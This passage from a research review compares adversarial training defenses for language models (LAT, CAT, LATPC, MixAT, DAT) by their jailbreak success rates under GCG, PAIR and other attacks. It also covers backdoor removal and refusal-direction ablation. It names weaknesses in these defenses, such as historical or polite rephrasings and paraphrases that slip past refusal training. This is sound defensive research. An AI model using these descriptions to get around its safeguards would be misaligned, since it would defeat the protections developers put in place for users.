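Training with a targeted search made the model much more robust against GCG and prefilling than training with a search that only steered it away from refusing, though the two versions were about equally robust against some other attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks for the targeted version by hand. One jailbreak presented a harmful question as an interest in history, similar to the past-tense requests that got around ordinary refusal training.

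Targeted LAT did better with backdoors, where the developer really doesn't know the harmful input. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models with planted backdoors to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. Ordinary preference training helped little. In one case, it raised a safety rating of the answers given after the trigger from −12.9 to −8.7, while adding LAT raised the rating to 2.7. LAT succeeded with all five models. The developer did need examples of the general kind of harm to give the search a target, so this is evidence about cases where the trigger is unknown but the behavior is roughly known.

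The method also takes little compute. Sheshadri and colleagues found that R2D2 needed over 700 times as many forward and backward passes as targeted LAT. Using a similar count, Xhonneux and colleagues estimated that continuous attacks reduce compute by a factor of at least 299. Such counts exaggerate the practical difference, because GCG can test many candidate prompts in parallel. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU-hours as targeted LAT.

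### How far robustness to altered token vectors carries over

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They also tested a variant, CAPO, which uses the same kind of altered token vectors with a different loss. CAPO compares the model with its original version and aims for a fixed gap between the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer, so it needs no ordinary conversations in training. These are the success rates for four of the models:

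| Model | GCG, before and after CAT | PAIR, before and after CAT | PAIR after CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | not reported |

CAT protected all four models against GCG, although it never trained on a suffix. It protected them much less reliably against PAIR's fluent rewritings. After CAPO training, PAIR failed every time on Gemma, Phi-3-mini and a fifth model, Zephyr 7B, and succeeded 7.5% of the time on Mistral. Since CAT and CAPO both alter the token vectors, the difference probably comes from the loss and the training settings. CAT's weakness against PAIR therefore does not prove that token vectors are the wrong place to search. Each rate comes from only 40 requests, so a difference of a few points means little.

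The alterations themselves were necessary, since Gemma's robustness did not improve when Xhonneux and colleagues trained it with the CAPO loss but no alterations. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to altered token vectors and its resistance to GCG. That is weaker evidence than such a high correlation would usually be, because the reported significance level implies only four data points, all of them versions of the same small Gemma model.

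Another observation by Xhonneux and colleagues suggests that this training may not cover every phrasing. Their training requests were nearly all commands. In conversation, the trained models refused requests in that style but accepted polite versions of the same requests, including harmful ones. The R2D2 model did the same. A polite request means the same as a command, so one might expect the two to produce similar internal states, but the protection did not reliably extend to polite requests. Xhonneux and colleagues list the quality and breadth of the harmful requests as a limitation of their method, and suggest larger and more varied training data for attacks that it does not cover.

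### Removing the signal behind refusal

Yi and colleagues' method, LATPC, replaces the search with a calculation. It records activations for harmful and harmless requests and averages the difference between them, which gives an estimate $\hat D$ of the pattern behind refusal. It then keeps only the components of $\hat D$ that vary least from one pair of requests to the next. During training, it changes the activations $H$ of each harmful request to

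$$\hat H=H-\lambda\,M\odot\hat D,$$

where $M$ marks the components to keep, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The model learns to refuse even with this pattern weakened. This imitates what Yi and colleagues think jailbreaks do, but it does not look for the worst alteration of each request.

This kind of training moves the model's activations for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous closer to those for harmful requests, which explains much of the over-refusal. The second half of LATPC, which runs when the model is in use, detects these requests from their activations with simple classifiers and moves the activations back toward those of harmless requests.

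Yi and colleagues compared LATPC with both earlier versions of LAT on Llama-3 8B, using requests from HarmBench.

| Test | Original | LAT | Targeted LAT | LATPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 20.8% | 2.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| PAIR success | 62.4% | 39.0% | 11.3% | 17.0% |
| Adaptive Attack success | 91.8% | 85.5% | 12.9% | 13.8% |
| Borderline harmless requests refused | 10.0% | 37.2% | 44.6% | 26.2% |

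The advantage of giving the search a target appears again here, and all three methods increased over-refusal. (Elsewhere in the paper, Yi and colleagues give LATPC's over-refusal rate as 36.2%, which would leave it almost level with LAT.)

The results against Adaptive Attack are fragile. When the same trained models were tested on requests from another collection, AdvBench, the attack succeeded 67% of the time against targeted LAT and 63% against LATPC. On HarmBench, switching off LATPC's correction of harmless requests raised the attack's success rate from 13.8% to 67.9%. Yi and colleagues designed that correction to reduce refusals, so most of the gain against this attack did not come from the adversarial training. The benefit also varied between models, with LATPC cutting the attack's success rate from 94.3% to 26.4% on Mistral 7B but only from 88.7% to 79.2% on Qwen2 7B.

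Abbas and colleagues studied how LAT changes the refusal pattern by comparing three versions of Llama-2 7B Chat: the original, one trained with altered token vectors, and one trained with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they took the difference in activations and measured how much of the variation in those differences lay along the two most important directions. Those two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation after LAT, compared with 54% in the original and 49% after training on token vectors. They had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, but it concentrated refusal in fewer.

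Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations and gave it 520 harmful requests. The original refused 20.4% of them, the LAT version 16.9%, and the version trained on token vectors 38.1%. The gap between the first two is within the margin of error, but LAT gave no protection here. Removing the LAT model's direction also did the most damage to refusal in all three models. The LAT model held up slightly better when they removed directions taken from the other two.

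This attack requires access to the model's activations, so it is a greater threat to downloadable models than to those behind a chat service. It also raises a doubt about the case for LAT, because if LAT makes refusal depend more on one or two directions, a prompt that happens to weaken them could be especially effective. Abbas and colleagues did not test such prompts, and they studied only one older model.

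An unlearning experiment gives better evidence that targeted LAT changes more than surface behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. The retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without LAT and 59.9% in models trained with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but did not remove most of it.

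### Unreachable states and unstable results

No prompt could produce many of the altered states used in this kind of training. *MIXAT* (2025) argues that this is why such methods often leave models open to a wide range of real attacks. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but see it as an advantage, because a search restricted to states that known prompts can produce would have the same gaps as those prompts, while a wider search might include states that unknown prompts would produce.

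Both can be right. If the altered states include every state that a jailbreak can produce, the impossible ones do not weaken the protection, though training on them may make the model less useful. The serious problem is a jailbreak whose state lies outside the altered set. A request wrapped in a long story may produce a state far from that of the plain request, which would fit CAT's weak results against PAIR. To address this, *MIXAT* starts from rephrased requests and alters their token vectors, which moves the search into regions that real jailbreaks occupy. This combines varied data with a search inside the model, much as the image researchers did when they added adversarial training to PixMix.

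Larger alterations would also cover more states, but in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments with Gemma, they made the model more robust and less useful. At one extreme, the model was robust but had no useful ability left. Nobody has a principled way to choose the size of alterations to hidden layers. Casper and colleagues found it hard to interpret a given size there, and describe LAT as less predictable than adversarial training on inputs.

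LAT's performance also depends on which layer is altered. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept the one with the best clean and robust performance, so the 68% in the image experiment comes from the best layer they tried. If they judged robust performance on the 18 held-out attacks, those attacks were not entirely held out. Sheshadri and colleagues partly address this problem. After trying different layers, they settled on altering four evenly spaced ones, which worked for both jailbreaks and backdoors. But they too report that the data, the layers and the size of the alterations strongly affected the results, and that training could become unstable.

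This sensitivity may explain why LAT's published results were hard to reproduce. *MIXAT* reports scores for two LAT versions of Llama-3 8B, apparently the released model and one retrained for the paper. The any-attack success rate was 40.0% against the first and 67.5% against the second, and human-written attacks succeeded 25.0% and 52.5% of the time. CAT was easier to reproduce, with any-attack rates of 70.0% and 67.5% for the corresponding versions of Zephyr 7B.

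This evidence comes from one team, and the retraining may have used poorer settings. Sheshadri and colleagues got similar results from three training runs with different random seeds, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A method that works well only when its inventors apply it can still be useful to a laboratory with time to tune it, but a developer should not assume that a newly trained LAT model will be as robust as the published one.

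### Are plain harmful requests enough?

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) directly tests the need for varied attacks, but with a different kind of defense. It leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and rescales the outputs of 20% of the attention heads. For each prompt token, it multiplies each selected head's output by a factor between 0.2 and 5, set by a small calculation on that head's activations. Training selects the heads and learns the calculation at the same time, using refusals for harmful requests and normal answers for harmless ones. This is not LAT because it doesn't search for a worst-case alteration, but it still provides evidence on whether jailbreaks share an internal mechanism that a few examples can reach.

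The main experiments used only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. The researchers trained four versions of each of five models, which had 7 to 27 billion parameters, and tested them on nine kinds of harmful prompt. The undefended models rejected 71% of these prompts on average. The table gives the share that each version rejected, averaged over the five models.

| Harmful training examples | All nine kinds | Human-written jailbreaks | PAIR |
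|---|---|---|---|
| 15 plain requests | 96.44% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 15 GCG prompts | 97.18% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.32% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Five of each | 96.58% | 88.7% | 92.3% |

Training on plain requests worked practically as well overall as training on the mixture. This supports the idea of a shared mechanism, because the plain-request training included no jailbreaks. In the WildJailbreak experiments, by contrast, a Llama 2 model trained only on plain requests still answered 57.5% of the test jailbreaks. But that model had no earlier safety training, whereas all five models here already refused many attacks. *AttentionSwitch* may mainly strengthen a refusal mechanism that earlier and more varied training had built.

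The comparison is a weak test of variety for other reasons too. The mixture contained only five examples of each kind, and it did worse than plain requests on human-written jailbreaks, mostly because of two of the five models. Increasing the data of the same three kinds to 60 harmful and 60 harmless examples raised the average to 99.05%, a larger gain than changing the mixture of 15 produced. Six of the nine kinds of test prompt were token searches, several of them closely related to GCG, so the average is weak evidence about fluent attacks. None of the nine used translation or the past tense.

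When attackers could adapt to the defense, the version trained on plain requests rejected 85.2% of GCG and PAIR attacks. The undefended models rejected 59% of attacks of the same two types.

These results suggest that a developer with little data can get most of the available protection against known kinds of attack by training on plain harmful requests. The choice of attack data still matters, however. Replacing the plain requests with human-written jailbreaks cut PAIR's success rate from 6.2% to 1.5%, even though neither training set included PAIR attacks, and raised over-refusal only from 10.3% to 11.1%. A few realistic, fluent attacks seem to help more than either plain requests or optimized suffixes.

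## The defenses compared and combined on the same models

The results so far come from different models, requests and judges, which makes it hard to tell which defense is best. Two projects each tested several defenses on the same language models with the same attacks, and each also combined varied prompts with a search inside the model. If language models behave like image classifiers, each defense should fail mainly on attacks unlike those in its training, and the combination should do better than either part, as happened when Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix to adversarial training.

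### Paraphrases and suffixes

The first project, *MIXAT*, ran most of its experiments on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that answered 85% of plain harmful requests before any of this training. One of its defenses, PAP-AT, trains the model to refuse paraphrases of harmful requests. Another language model writes each paraphrase using one of 40 persuasion strategies, chosen at random. PAP-AT is close to data augmentation because it doesn't search for the most damaging paraphrase.

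PAP-AT cut the success rate of this kind of paraphrase from 87.5% to 2.5%, but GCG suffixes still worked on 55% of requests. Against R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, no suffix worked, but paraphrases succeeded 65% of the time. For both models, 77.5% of requests succeeded in at least one of seven tests.

This looks like the reversal in the image experiments, where augmentation worked better against random distortions and adversarial training worked better against optimized ones. But PAP-AT and R2D2 differ both in whether they search for attacks and in which kind of attack they train on. The comparison therefore shows that protection was strongest against attacks similar to those used in training, but it is weak evidence about the value of searching.

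PAP-AT also left the model answering 17.5% of plain harmful requests, because it had seen only paraphrases in training. The WildJailbreak model trained only on jailbreak-style prompts had a similar problem.

R2D2 is somewhat weaker than it looks in these tests. PAIR, which also rewrites requests, succeeded against it only 7.5% of the time on the main set of 40 requests, but 87.5% of the time on 40 harmful requests from another collection.

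### Searching around a paraphrase

The main method in the paper, MixAT, starts from a paraphrase and then searches for the most damaging change to its token vectors. Let $P(x)$ be the set of paraphrases of a request $x$, and let $B(x,\varepsilon)$ be all changes to the token vectors of $x$ up to size $\varepsilon$. PAP-AT trains on examples from $P(x)$, and CAT searches $B(x,\varepsilon)$. A simpler combination, DualAT, uses both sets side by side:

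$$\Delta_{\text{DualAT}}(x)=P(x)\,\cup\,B(x,\varepsilon).$$

MixAT applies the changes to the paraphrases themselves:

$$\Delta_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in P(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

For each training batch, MixAT uses paraphrases with probability $\alpha$ (0.5 by default) and plain requests otherwise. In both cases, it alters the token vectors with a ten-step gradient search. DualAT alters only the plain requests. The loss has the same three parts as R2D2's. The training data contain 100 harmful requests, with about seven ordinary conversations for every harmful example.

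In another version, MixAT with suffixes, 10% of the prompts carry GCG suffixes, 45% are paraphrases and 45% are plain requests. Training Zephyr-7B on one H200 processor took about 2 hours with ordinary MixAT and 16 hours with suffixes.

The table gives attack success rates on Zephyr-7B. An attack counts as familiar if the defense used that method in training. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to repeatedly revise a request. The any-attack rate also covers plain requests and AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts by mutation and recombination.

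| Defense | Familiar attacks | Held-out rephrasing attacks | Held-out GCG suffixes | Held-out human-written jailbreaks | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | PAP 87.5%, TAP 85%, PAIR 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 | GCG 0% | PAP 65%, TAP 15%, PAIR 7.5% | (familiar) | 45% | 77.5% |
| CAT (retrained) | none | PAP 25%, TAP 27.5%, PAIR 55% | 12.5% | 0% | 67.5% |
| PAP-AT | PAP 2.5% | TAP 5%, PAIR 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
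| DualAT | PAP 2.5% | TAP 10%, PAIR 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | PAP 0% | TAP 0%, PAIR 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% |
| MixAT with suffixes | PAP 0%, GCG 2.5% | TAP 2.5%, PAIR 5% | (familiar) | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Even DualAT, the simple combination, was far more robust than either of its parts. PAP-AT was weak against suffixes and human-written jailbreaks, CAT was weak against rephrasing, and DualAT greatly reduced both weaknesses. Training on the test attacks does not fully explain the improvement, because DualAT and MixAT trained on neither suffixes nor human-written jailbreaks. TAP and PAIR are closer to the training data, since they also produce fluent rewritings.

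### What forty requests can show

All these rates come from 40 requests, so MixAT's 15% means six successes. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of requests, and $z=1.96$ gives a 95% interval. With $\hat p=6/40$, the interval runs from about 7% to 29%. The same calculation gives 12% to 38% for DualAT's nine successes and 62% to 88% for the 31 successes against PAP-AT. The advantage of combining the two kinds of training is therefore clear, but the difference between DualAT and MixAT in the table could easily be chance.

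(The text of *MIXAT* gives the rate for MixAT as 12.5%, one request fewer than its main table. The lower figure probably leaves out the human-written jailbreaks, since a separate count without them also gives 12.5%.)

The interval accounts only for variation in which requests were chosen. The attacks also involve chance, and three runs against the same CAT model gave any-attack rates of 70%, 40% and 55%. PAIR's success rate alone ranged from 5% to 42.5%. MixAT's any-attack rates varied less, at 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%, and training MixAT three times with different random seeds gave 12.5% each time. These repeats used fewer kinds of attack than the main table.

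A larger test used 240 requests but left out GCG because it would have taken six days of computing for each model. The any-attack rate was 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. On the original 40 requests, the same attacks had never succeeded against MixAT. The small sample therefore made MixAT look slightly more robust than it is, but its lead over CAT held up in the larger test.

The main tests also used compressed models, which store each parameter in four bits. When the researchers trained and tested Zephyr-7B without compression, the any-attack rate rose to 22.5% for MixAT and 90% for CAT. Models deployed without compression will probably have somewhat less protection than the main table shows.

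### Why the combination works

The best evidence for MixAT over DualAT comes from a series of training runs that varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. MixAT had the lower any-attack rate at eight of the nine settings, averaging 14% compared with 38% for DualAT. Each run again used only 40 requests, but a difference this consistent is unlikely to be luck.

The same series isolates the effect of the search inside the model. When every training prompt was a paraphrase, altering the token vectors reduced the any-attack rate from 77.5% to 12.5%. GCG's success rate fell from 55% to 2.5%, and that of human-written jailbreaks fell from 57.5% to 10%. The runs used the same paraphrasing method and number of training steps, so the search must account for most of the difference.

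Variety in the prompts was just as necessary. With this shorter training schedule, CAT, which searches only around plain requests, had an any-attack rate of 75%. Paraphrasing 10% of the prompts cut the rate to 22.5%, and no higher proportion was clearly best.

A further experiment replaced the paraphrases with GCG suffixes and kept the search over token vectors. This gave much weaker protection.

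| Model and starting prompts | Familiar attack | Held-out rephrasing attacks | Other held-out attack | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, paraphrases | PAP 0% | TAP 0%, PAIR 0% | GCG 12.5% | 15% |
| Zephyr-7B, suffixes | GCG 2.5% | PAP 37.5%, TAP 32.5%, PAIR 50% | none | 70% |
| Llama3-8B, paraphrases | PAP 0% | TAP 2.5%, PAIR 2.5% | GCG 22.5% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B, suffixes | GCG 5% | PAP 35%, TAP 42.5%, PAIR 55% | none | 67.5% |

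Starting from suffixes was hardly better than CAT alone. The researchers attribute this to the lower diversity of suffixes, which is plausible because optimized suffixes leave the original request unchanged, while paraphrases rewrite it. However, the suffixes were prepared in advance, so they did not adapt as the model changed. The table also slightly overstates how much paraphrases protect against suffixes, because CAT without any paraphrases already reduced GCG's success rate to 12.5% on Zephyr-7B and 7.5% on Llama3-8B.

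One possible explanation is that suffixes stay closer to the plain request than paraphrases do. The researchers measured this for a single harmful request, using a separate model that represents a whole text as a vector. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction as the plain request, the suffix version scored 0.88, the plain request with altered token vectors scored 0.90, and the paraphrase scored 0.80. A search around the plain request might therefore reach many suffixes but few paraphrases, which would fit CAT's results. But one request is only an illustration, and altering the paraphrase's token vectors barely moved it further from the original request (0.79).

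Like other adversarial training, this method also has to repeat its inner search as the model changes, even though its starting paraphrases come from another model. When the researchers generated all the adversarial examples against the original model before training, the any-attack rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama3-8B. (The paper's text gives 52.5% for the last figure.)

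The researchers trained CAT and MixAT with code in which a bug let the search affect the training of the model's parameters. After CAT's developers pointed out the bug, the researchers fixed it and found no significant change in performance.

### Other models and other attacks

Training on paraphrases alone protected Zephyr-7B well against other rephrasing attacks, but it protected some other models much less. The table shows attack success rates on each model before and after PAP-AT.

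| Model | Familiar: PAP | Held-out, similar: PAIR | Held-out, different: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 87.5% → 2.5% | 97.5% → 15% | 85% → 55% |
| Llama3-8B | 45% → 2.5% | 67.5% → 22.5% | 47.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 67.5% → 5% | 77.5% → 22.5% | 57.5% → 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.5% → 10% | 95% → 65% | 80% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.5% → 10% | 82.5% → 50% | 70% → 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60% → 35% | 97.5% → 92.5% | 70% → 80% |

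On every model, PAP-AT reduced the success of familiar paraphrases, and it usually helped less as the test attacks became less similar to the training attacks. Mintun and colleagues found a similar pattern with image corruptions. On four of the six models, PAP-AT had almost no effect on suffix attacks or seemed to make them slightly more effective, though a difference of a few points is within the noise.

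Qwen2.5-32B is a special case because it did not learn PAP-AT's training task well. Familiar paraphrases still succeeded 35% of the time after training. PAP-AT also barely protected the model against PAIR or TAP, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%, but these results were not simply a failure to generalize. More training might have helped, but MixAT reached 0% on the same kind of paraphrase in the same number of steps, even though it used paraphrases for only about half of its harmful prompts. MixAT's changes to the token vectors apparently made training on each paraphrase more effective.

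MixAT, which combines CAT and PAP-AT, had a lower any-attack rate than either one on all six models, but its rate varied widely between models. It was 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, 12.5% on Llama3.1-8B and 15% on Qwen2.5-14B, but 52.5% on Mistral-7B, where GCG succeeded 40% of the time and PAIR 25%. CAT and PAP-AT did far worse on Mistral-7B, with rates of 95% and 100%.

Other defenses also vary in effectiveness between models. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares activation consistency training with another training defense on five models, using fixed jailbreak templates on new requests. On Qwen3-1.7B, the templates succeeded 2.4% of the time after activation consistency training and 51.0% after the other defense. On GPT-OSS-20B, the order reversed (4.5% and 0%, respectively), but the 95% intervals overlap. A ranking of defenses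 on one model is therefore weak evidence of their ranking on another.

The MixAT paper also tests four attacks that were new to all the defenses it compares. The results give little reason to prefer MixAT over simpler internal training.

| Held-out attack and model | No defense | CAT | LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST suffixes, Llama3-8B | 12.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Many-example prompts, Llama3-8B | 94% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
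| Requests in code form, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Words drawn in text characters, Llama3-8B | 68% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

These results support training against altered representations, because CAT and LAT used no jailbreaks in training and still resisted two attacks that look nothing like paraphrases or suffixes. The main weakness of such training in these experiments is fluent rewriting, and training on paraphrases is useful because it addresses that weakness.

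### Two sources of error

The second project is the work by Hu and colleagues, which sets out more clearly why both parts should be necessary. The quantity that a developer wants to keep low is the worst-case loss, averaged over the whole distribution $q$ of prompts $x$ and harmful answers $y$:

$$R_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

In practice, the developer has a limited set of training prompts and an imperfect search. If $R_D$ is the true worst-case loss averaged over the training prompts, and $\hat R$ is the loss that the search actually finds on them, then

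$$R_{\text{pop}}-\hat R=\underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_D)}_{\text{poor coverage}}+\underbrace{(R_D-\hat R)}_{\text{poor search}}.$$

More varied prompts reduce the first part, while a better search reduces only the second. In image models, augmentation addresses the first part by improving coverage, and adversarial training addresses the second by improving the search.

Hu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dangerous prompt in the same way. Some, including most GCG suffixes, work because of a quirk in one model. Others are natural lead-ins to a harmful answer, so they tend to work on many models trained on similar text. A search against one model easily finds the first kind but can miss the second.

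Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates natural prompts with a diffusion language model called LLaDA. An ordinary language model learns which answers follow a given prompt. A diffusion language model learns the distribution of prompts and answers together, so it can also work backward from an answer to prompts that might have led to it. Training then has four steps:

1. Take 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench training set, each with the opening of a harmful answer.
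2. Use the diffusion model to generate 1,000 prompts that fit each opening.
3. Run these prompts on the model that needs protection and keep the 16 that draw the most harmful answers to each request, for a total of 1,600.
4. Train the model to refuse these prompts while a CAT-style search alters their token vectors. A further part of the loss keeps the model close to its original behavior on ordinary conversations.

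The diffusion prompts were much more varied than those from GCG or from random changes to the text, with an average pairwise similarity of 0.178, the lowest of the methods compared. In a separate test, prompts aimed at Llama3-8B also worked on five other models much more often than GCG suffixes did. This supports the idea that the diffusion prompts exploit natural patterns in language instead of one model's quirks.

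### A bound and its assumptions

Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated prompts can stand in for training on real ones if the generator is accurate enough. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the worst-case loss averaged over prompts from the diffusion model. Then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

Here $M$ is a limit on the size of the worst-case loss, and $\varepsilon$ is a limit on the total variation distance between the distributions of the generator's prompts and real ones, averaged over harmful answers. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the size of the alterations.

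The proof compares, for each harmful answer, the average loss over its real prompts with the average over its generated prompts. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, these two averages differ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance. Averaging over all harmful answers gives the result. With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap is at most 1.

The mathematics is sound, but the conditions are hard to meet in the actual experiments:

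- The loss must have a limit. Hu and colleagues point out that clipping would guarantee one, but they removed the loss thresholds from CAT because the model became more robust without them. They also set the maximum size of the alterations to $10^7$, in effect no limit, so only the number of search steps restrains the attack.
- The generator must be accurate, but nobody knows the true distribution of prompts that lead to harmful answers, so $\varepsilon$ is unknown. For long texts, the total variation distance can be close to its maximum of 1 even when two distributions look similar. The bound would then be close to $2M$, which is true of any two averages of numbers between $-M$ and $M$.
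- The bound concerns prompts as they come from the generator. DAT keeps only the most harmful 16 of every 1,000, which is a different distribution.
- The two sides of the bound are averages over entire distributions. The experiments use 1,600 prompts for 100 requests, and the bound does not include the error from such a small sample.

A more basic limit is that $R_{\text{pop}}$ takes the worst alteration of each prompt but averages over prompts. An attacker can also choose the prompt, and one that is rare in natural language adds almost nothing to the average. The theorem is best taken as a reason to try better generators, and the evidence for DAT has to come from the experiments.

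### What coverage and search each contribute

Hu and colleagues tested the defenses on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a different collection from the one they used in training. The "random variation" attack makes 1,000 randomly altered copies of a request, for example by scrambling words or changing capital letters, and succeeds if any copy works. "Diffusion prompts" come from the same kind of generator that DAT uses in training. The results are for Llama3-8B. The any-attack rate also includes 1,000 attempts at each unaltered request.

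| Training | Familiar attacks | Held-out attacks | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | GCG 39%, PAIR 30%, random variation 99%, diffusion prompts 98% | 100% |
| CAT | none | GCG 4%, PAIR 13%, random variation 0%, diffusion prompts 88% | 88% |
| LAT | none | GCG 9%, PAIR 15%, random variation 0%, diffusion prompts 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with suffixes | GCG 4% | PAIR 3%, random variation 2%, diffusion prompts 77% | 77% |
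| Diverse prompts alone | diffusion prompts 23% | GCG 20%, PAIR 13%, random variation 88% | 88% |
| DAT | diffusion prompts 32% | GCG 8%, PAIR 8%, random variation 0% | 36% |

CAT and diverse prompts alone have the same any-attack rate, but CAT fails on diffusion prompts, while training on diverse prompts fails on random variation. DAT combines the two and avoids the worst failures of both. This result is close to the fourth statement drawn from the image experiments, that adversarial training on suitably varied data protects better than either method alone.

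The failure on random variation may seem to contradict the image results, where augmentation was the better defense against random distortions. However, an attack that gets 1,000 tries is a crude search for a weak point. If every copy had the same independent chance $p$ of working, an 88% success rate would require only

$$p=1-(1-0.88)^{1/1000}\approx 0.2\%.$$

So the model might still refuse nearly every copy, but the calculation is rough, and real requests differ in difficulty. The lack of resemblance between the diffusion prompts and the random copies probably matters too, since the prompts are mostly natural text and the copies contain scrambled words and odd characters.

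DAT's advantage over CAT on Llama3-8B comes almost entirely from diffusion prompts, the familiar attack, which succeeded 88% of the time against CAT and 32% against DAT. GCG did slightly better against DAT, PAIR did slightly worse, and random variation failed against both. Without the diffusion prompts, the published rates imply an any-attack rate of 13% to 17% for CAT and 8% to 18% for DAT, so either defense could have a small advantage.

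The test requests were new, so DAT had not simply memorized its training prompts. But they used a known attack method, so they were "unseen" only in the mildest sense. Hu and colleagues would presumably reply that diffusion prompts are a sample of natural language and vary far more than prompts from a single attack method, and the prompts' low similarity to one another supports that. The obvious check would be to test DAT on past-tense and translated requests, the paper's two opening examples, but none of the five attacks in its main results uses either.

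The results on Qwen2.5-14B are more favorable to DAT.

| Training | Familiar attacks | Held-out attacks | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | none | GCG 9%, PAIR 14%, random variation 11%, diffusion prompts 92% | 93% |
| MixAT with suffixes | GCG 5% | PAIR 2%, random variation 0%, diffusion prompts 75% | 75% |
| DAT | diffusion prompts 14% | GCG 5%, PAIR 0%, random variation 2% | 18% |

Here DAT beat CAT on every held-out attack. This may be partly because DAT used a stronger search, with 40 steps on this model compared with CAT's 20. MixAT with suffixes did about as well as DAT on everything except the diffusion prompts.

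These tables also serve as an outside test of MixAT, since Hu and colleagues used the released models. In its developers' tests, the version with suffixes had any-attack rates of 15% on Llama3-8B and 5% on Qwen2.5-14B. In the new tests, they were 77% and 75%. Nearly all the increase came from adding one new kind of attack. MixAT's earlier results against GCG and PAIR held up well with new requests and a different judge, and it also resisted random variation, which was new to it. An any-attack rate covers only the attacks in the test, so it can rise sharply when someone adds another.

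MixAT may fail on diffusion prompts because the 40 persuasion strategies it trains on cover only a small part of the ways to lead up to a harmful answer. This seems likelier than Hu and colleagues' suggestion that it fails because it trains on attacks fitted to a particular model, such as GCG. Their suggestion does not explain much, because suffixes make up only a tenth of MixAT's training prompts and the paraphrases come from a model that never sees the target.

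### More prompts and better prompts

Hu and colleagues also varied the number and quality of the prompts that DAT used on Llama3-8B. Both experiments measured success with diffusion prompts, the familiar attack.

| Prompts kept for each request | Success of familiar diffusion prompts |
|---|---|
| The single most effective | 54% |
| The 16 most effective | 22% |
| The 16 least effective | 61% |

(The 22% is lower than the 32% in the main results for the same number of prompts. The comparison of the 16 best with the 16 worst adjusts for how often the models answered harmless requests, which may account for the difference.)

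Going from one effective prompt to 16 more than halved the success rate. This supports the claim that better coverage reduces failures, at least within the generator's distribution. The experiment has no held-out attack, so it cannot show whether extra diffusion prompts also help against other kinds of rewriting.

The quality of the prompts mattered more than their number, and one effective prompt gave slightly better protection than 16 ineffective ones. Prompts that fail to draw a harmful answer even from an undefended model may not express a harmful request, so training on them would teach the model little about what to refuse. Sharma and colleagues gave a similar warning about low-quality attack examples. It may be best to generate many candidates and discard most of them, even though the theorem no longer applies after filtering.

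## Whether prompts are enough like images for the lesson to apply

The results for MixAT and DAT fit the image experiments, but two methods tested on a handful of models could fit by coincidence. A developer who wants to rely on the image evidence needs a reason to expect language models to behave like image classifiers. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Altering an input leaves the right answer unchanged, so a model can learn from altered inputs paired with the original answer.
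2. Researchers can measure how similar the training alterations are to the test alterations, which tells them roughly how far protection should extend.
3. Some threats are average-case, so it helps to do well on typical alterations as well as on the worst one.

### Does the right answer stay the same?

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) notes that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, unlike noise added to an image. Its attack therefore left the original passage unchanged and added a sentence that did not contradict the correct answer.

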